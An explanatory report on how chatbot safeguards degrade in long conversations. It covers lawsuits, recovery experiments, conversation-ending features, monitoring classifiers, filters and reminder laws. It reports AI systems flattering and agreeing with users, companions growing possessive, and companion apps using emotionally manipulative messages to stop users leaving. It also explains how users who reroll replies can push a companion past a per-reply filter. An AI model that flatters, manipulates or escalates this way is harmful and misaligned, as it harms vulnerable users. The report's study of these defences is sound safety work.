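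Some companies have limited long use without publishing figures on how their safeguards hold up in long conversations. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and set a limit of two hours a day until then. The company cited concerns about how open-ended chat affects teenagers even when its content filters work. That is a different concern from filters failing as a chat gets longer. It is unclear whether Character.AI, Replika, Meta or Google measured how their safeguards held up over long conversations in 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't substitute for those measurements, because a different model with a romantic persona prompt may behave very differently.

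### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, especially to parents. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company worked to make users dependent.

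Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors, and refers to earlier suits by parents. In Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them. The courts have yet to decide the states' claims.

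The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's memory reinforces whatever users share and draws them further into engagement. It describes the Raine case and that of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced over several weeks that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their communications and flattered him in 91 per cent. These averages show that the chatbot was extremely agreeable, but not whether it was more agreeable in the last week than in the first, so we can't tell from them whether its safeguards weakened with length or were poor from the start.

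It is unclear whether any of the nine states cites OpenAI's August 2025 post. The post could help them, because a company that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations has a stronger duty to warn people. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", which implies that it knew before it published the post. But it gave no date, and Adam Raine had died more than four months before the post, so his parents would need other evidence of what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

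For later cases, OpenAI could argue that the post was a public warning. The states could reply that few parents read a company's blog, and that a warning inside a long chat would reach the people at risk. If a court orders OpenAI to hand over its internal tests, the results may show when the company first saw safeguards weaken and how often those safeguards failed at each conversation length.

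## What slows or reverses escalation?

The surest way to undo escalation is to remove the escalated messages from the text the model reads. Asking the model to ignore them is much less effective. Other measures add warnings to the context, check replies before the user sees them, or limit how long people chat. Nearly all the evidence comes from general assistants and simulated conversations, not from companion apps in use.

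### Fresh starts and shortened transcripts

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested how well models recover after a user has pushed them towards a wrong answer. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions while a user insisted, more and more strongly, on the same wrong option. Then either the user withdrew the claim or the software changed the transcript, and the model answered again. The main measure compares the result with a conversation that never contained any pressure:

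`residue = P(wrong option after recovery) − P(wrong option without pressure)`

After the user asked Mistral-7B to ignore the earlier pressure, the residue was still 0.25 on one question set and 0.66 on the other. The table shows how many of the 14 model and question-set pairs met a strict standard for returning almost to normal.

| Attempted repair | Pairings restored |
|---|---|
| Retraction by the user, a system instruction or a self-check, with the transcript unchanged | 2–3 |
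| A neutral summary in place of the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts of the task | 12 |
| Removal of every message that contained pressure | 14 |

Removing all of the pressure was almost certain to earn a perfect score, because the model then reads nearly the same text as in the comparison conversation. The results of partial removal are more informative. Removing some of the pressure helped, but models returned to normal only when all of it was gone. If companions behave similarly, telling Rowan to forget that she ever liked his jealousy would do little for Maya, and going back to a point before her joke would work better.

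When Shnaidman added trusted evidence about the question and left the pressure in the transcript, average accuracy rose from 37 to 93 per cent. A companion has no reference text that settles how jealous it should be. The nearest equivalent might be a persona prompt that describes how Rowan should treat Maya's friendships, but the study did not test this.

A fresh start also removes everything the user wanted to keep. Huang and colleagues found that in real chats, replacing each of the model's old replies with a one-sentence summary often produced answers at least as good as the full transcript did, using about an eighth of the text. Deleting the whole history made answers much worse. These chats covered subjects such as coding, science and creative writing, and more than a third of the later messages made sense without any history, but few messages to a lover character would.

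Li and colleagues found that replacing a reply with the word "Acknowledged" improved scores by 0.069. Repeating the word until it was as long as the original reply improved them by 0.068, so the benefit doesn't come from shortening the transcript. They recommend changing only the replies that do harm, but they found those replies by rerunning each conversation without them, which would be slow and expensive in a live chat.

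A companion's old replies also preserve its writing style. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. A summary that kept every fact about the relationship would lose these. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion. After an update made it colder, the user felt something like grief and stopped using it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends preserving shared history when a company upgrades a companion.

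That advice conflicts with the evidence for deleting history, at least when the history is making the companion possessive. An app could let the user return to an earlier point in the conversation and keep a copy of the messages after it. The app would also have to handle saved notes, because the measures that make memory less sycophantic do not erase a note about Rowan's jealousy.

### Ending the chat

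In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end conversations in its consumer apps. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says Anthropic developed the feature mainly because of its work on model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems may have interests that matter morally. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what the company calls apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end those conversations when it could.

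Claude may end a chat only if the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation. Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to encounter this. It also tells Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The exception makes sense because a person in crisis could be left with nobody to talk to, but it means the feature can't be used in the most dangerous escalations.

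After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send another message in it. They can immediately start a new chat, or edit and retry an earlier message to create a new branch of the old one. The earlier the branch begins, the more it interrupts the model's self-imitation. If a 60-message chat turned hostile at message 20, a branch from message 18 drops the hostile messages, while a branch from message 59 keeps nearly all of them. A user who wants the conversation to continue as before will choose the later point. Microsoft's turn limit for Bing, by contrast, always made the user start again with an empty transcript.

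Anthropic added branching so that people would not lose important long conversations. Losing one would matter even more to someone with a companion chatbot. The announcement includes no figures on how often Claude ends chats or what users do next.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests a milder version, in which a companion takes a timeout after a hostile exchange. The timeout is meant for cases where users abuse their companions, rather than cases where companions have become controlling. If Rowan announced in character that he was leaving for an hour, Maya might take it as punishment, so a neutral notice from the app would probably be safer.

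### OpenAI's safety summaries

Deleting history can also delete warning signs. If someone writes on Monday about wanting to die, then asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines in a new chat on Thursday, nothing in the model's empty transcript shows that the question calls for care.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short, factual notes that a model trained for safety reasoning writes about earlier signs of danger. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI says it keeps them for "a limited time" without specifying how long. The notes are meant to make the model more cautious, unlike the memory features that made models more agreeable, and OpenAI does not use them for general personalisation.

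OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within one chat. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in harm-to-others cases. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 per cent on suicide and self-harm and 52 per cent on harm to others. The training probably contributed more to the single-chat gains than the summaries did, because the summaries are designed to connect separate chats.

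OpenAI gives no baselines, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 10 to 15 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent. But the new rate can't exceed 100 per cent, which sets an upper limit on the old one:

`1.5 × old rate ≤ 100%, so old rate ≤ 67%`

Before the update, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these cases if 50 per cent is a relative increase in the rate of safe responses, or in at least half if it means 50 percentage points. These failure rates do not necessarily contradict the 95 per cent reliability that OpenAI reported in October 2025, because that figure came from a different set of hard conversations.

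The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A summary that wrongly recorded a plan to hurt someone could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously in later chats for no reason the user could see. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries in everyday chats. False alarms are more likely for a novelist writing about a murder or someone who has recovered from a crisis, but OpenAI does not report separate results for such users.

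According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning memory off does not disable safety features that draw on earlier chats. A person at risk therefore can't remove this protection by turning memory off, but someone who did so for privacy may not expect any notes from their chats to remain.

Safeguards that rely on history can also miss danger in a new account. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that the alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

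### Safeguards that read the whole conversation

A safeguard can also work outside the chatbot's own model. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested one built at Sword Health, a digital health company. A small classifier reads each user message along with all earlier turns. If it flags possible danger, a second model checks for false alarms, such as exaggeration or a story about the past. If the second model confirms the risk, the system instructs the chatbot how to reply next, based on clinical guidelines.

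Psychologists judged the results in simulated conversations. With the safeguard, the estimated chance of a proper response to danger rose from 28 to 88 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and from 63 to 89 per cent for GPT-5-chat. The system detected 92 per cent of the risky conversations, but only 57 per cent of the individual messages the psychologists marked as risky. In about a third of risky conversations, it raised its first alarm at least one turn after the psychologists would have.

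Detection did not get significantly worse in longer conversations, but only 47 conversations had 19 or more turns. The system also checks what the user writes for danger to the user or other people, so it would not detect that a companion had become possessive.

It wrongly flagged 15 per cent of safe conversations. To see what that could mean at scale, suppose 150 of every 100,000 conversations involve real danger, a share borrowed from OpenAI's estimate of how many users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week:

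`real alarms = 150 × 0.92 = 138`

`false alarms = 99,850 × 0.15 ≈ 14,980`

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. The true proportion should be higher, because the safe conversations in the test were based on mental health posts and were harder to classify than everyday conversations. A false alarm that leads the chatbot to ask how someone is feeling may be mildly annoying, but one that leads to a call to the police could be traumatic.

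Human reviewers can reduce such mistakes. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess chats flagged by automated systems, looking at the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Reading more of a chat helps a reviewer tell a threat from a story, but also exposes more of the user's private life. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the small group doing this work cannot keep up.

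*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard that tracks a conversation's direction. The researchers used real people's Reddit posts to create simulated users, who talked to three models for 34 turns. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for language related to delusions. The scores rose for simulated users based on people who often posted in communities about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and stayed level or fell for the others. When the researchers gave the chatbot the user's current score to take into account, the scores rose substantially less.

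The same score guided the chatbot and measured the result, so the chatbot might have changed how the simulated user wrote without changing what a real person would believe. The method could still suit companion chatbots. An app could score how possessive each of Rowan's replies is and add a corrective instruction when the scores rise, instead of waiting for a reply bad enough to block.

### Filters for users who reroll

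To work against rerolls, a filter has to check every candidate reply to a message. If it checked only the first, the user could skip that one and keep an unchecked reply.

In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) present SHIELD, a filter that uses a second language model to check replies for manipulation, violated boundaries, encouragement of isolation and similar problems. It either lets the reply through or produces a warning message. In a test on five models, SHIELD caught 59 per cent of concerning replies, which lowered the share of uncaught concerning replies from 12.9 to 5.2 per cent. It wrongly flagged 5 per cent of acceptable replies. Llama Guard 4, a filter for overtly dangerous content, caught none of the concerning replies when the researchers used it as the monitor, so filters of that kind may not detect signs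 of an unhealthy relationship.

The test used invented prompts with one reply each, and one of the paper's authors decided which replies were concerning. It did not include rerolls, which could weaken the filter. If 5.2 per cent of replies are concerning and get past the filter, and draws are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is 15 per cent in three draws and 41 per cent in ten. Three filtered replies are therefore slightly more likely to include a concerning one than a single unfiltered reply, for which the chance is 12.9 per cent. The filter still helps, since the chance in ten unfiltered draws would be 75 per cent, but a user who keeps rerolling is much more likely to see a concerning reply than the filter's error rate for single replies suggests.

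Even a perfect filter for single replies would allow escalation up to its threshold. A user could reroll each reply and keep the most intense one that passes, so the companion would become more intense until it reached the threshold. A judge that reads the whole conversation could compare each new reply with the companion's behavior at the start. But it could also flag a horror story that is getting darker because the user prefers it that way, so it would need a way to ask users whether they want the change.

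An app could also intervene before showing any reply. Chai's experiments chose the candidate with the highest engagement score, and a company could subtract a penalty for harm:

`chosen reply = argmax [engagement(r) − λ × harm(r)]`

A larger λ gives more weight to harm relative to engagement. Every candidate reply then needs an extra check, and users who want dark fiction may find the replies dull. Activation capping would also affect all candidates, but it would make a lover character behave more like an assistant.

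Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these measures with users who reroll. A researcher could simulate a user who keeps the most intense of three permitted replies at each of 60 turns, then compare no filter, a filter that checks single replies, and a judge that assesses the whole conversation. The test should also measure how often each safeguard interrupts stories that are meant to be dark.

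### Reminders every three hours

California and New York require companion apps to show notices during long sessions. The table compares the rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025). Its information on New York's penalties comes from the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

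| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the notice | Users the operator knows are minors | All users |
| When | At least every three hours of continuing use | At the start, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours of continuing use |
| What it must convey | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | The user is not communicating with a human |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

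California also requires a notice for users of any age whom the chatbot could mislead into thinking it was human. Neither state's notice rule limits how long someone can chat or requires the app to clear the transcript. An earlier version of the California bill, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required the three-hour notice for everyone. It would also have addressed the design of the companion itself, by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop it from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use it more. The final law omits that design requirement.

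At one exchange a minute, the first three-hour reminder during a session would arrive after 180 exchanges, whereas simulated conversations have deteriorated within ten. If the notice appears only on the screen, it also does not enter the model's context. A user who takes a break and returns to the same chat will find the same transcript, and Rowan will probably behave as before.

The reminder could still affect the user. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, argued that it interrupts a user's growing attachment to a machine. But in an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue that mandatory reminders may do little for people who have knowingly chosen a chatbot and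 could increase the distress of those who are already isolated. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them.

Direct evidence is lacking on whether the notices shorten companion sessions or reduce harm. A small study of breaks in general, which did not involve chatbots, gives little encouragement. In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), 16 people compared four ways of taking a break. Nine ranked a plain reminder last, and some found it easy to ignore.

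The companion's own replies may also counteract reminders. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative messages when users tried to leave. One character said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" A teenager who follows a reminder and says goodbye could receive a reply like this, so a rule against such messages might help more than another reminder.

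### Character.AI's restriction for minors

Character.AI went much further than either law by ending open-ended chat for minors. It announced the change on 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the interim two-hour daily limit would fall over the following weeks, and that the company planned to offer videos, stories and streams with characters instead. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says open-ended chats ended for users under 18 on 25 November.

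This prevents self-imitation, rerolls and memory from building on one another in open-ended chat for minors the company identifies. It also takes away conversations that caused no harm. The gradual reduction in hours may have made the loss easier than a sudden cutoff would have, but some teenagers could have moved to less regulated apps. Kieserman and colleagues warn of this risk with heavy restrictions in general.

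The restriction depends on knowing who is a minor. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how this would work. Age estimation can fail. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for many days on accounts registered to adults, it never switched them to its teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

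A different company's age checks may work better, but checking this would require Character.AI to publish how many minors its system misses and how many adults it wrongly locks out. It would also help to know how many of the teenagers who lost their chats began using another companion app.
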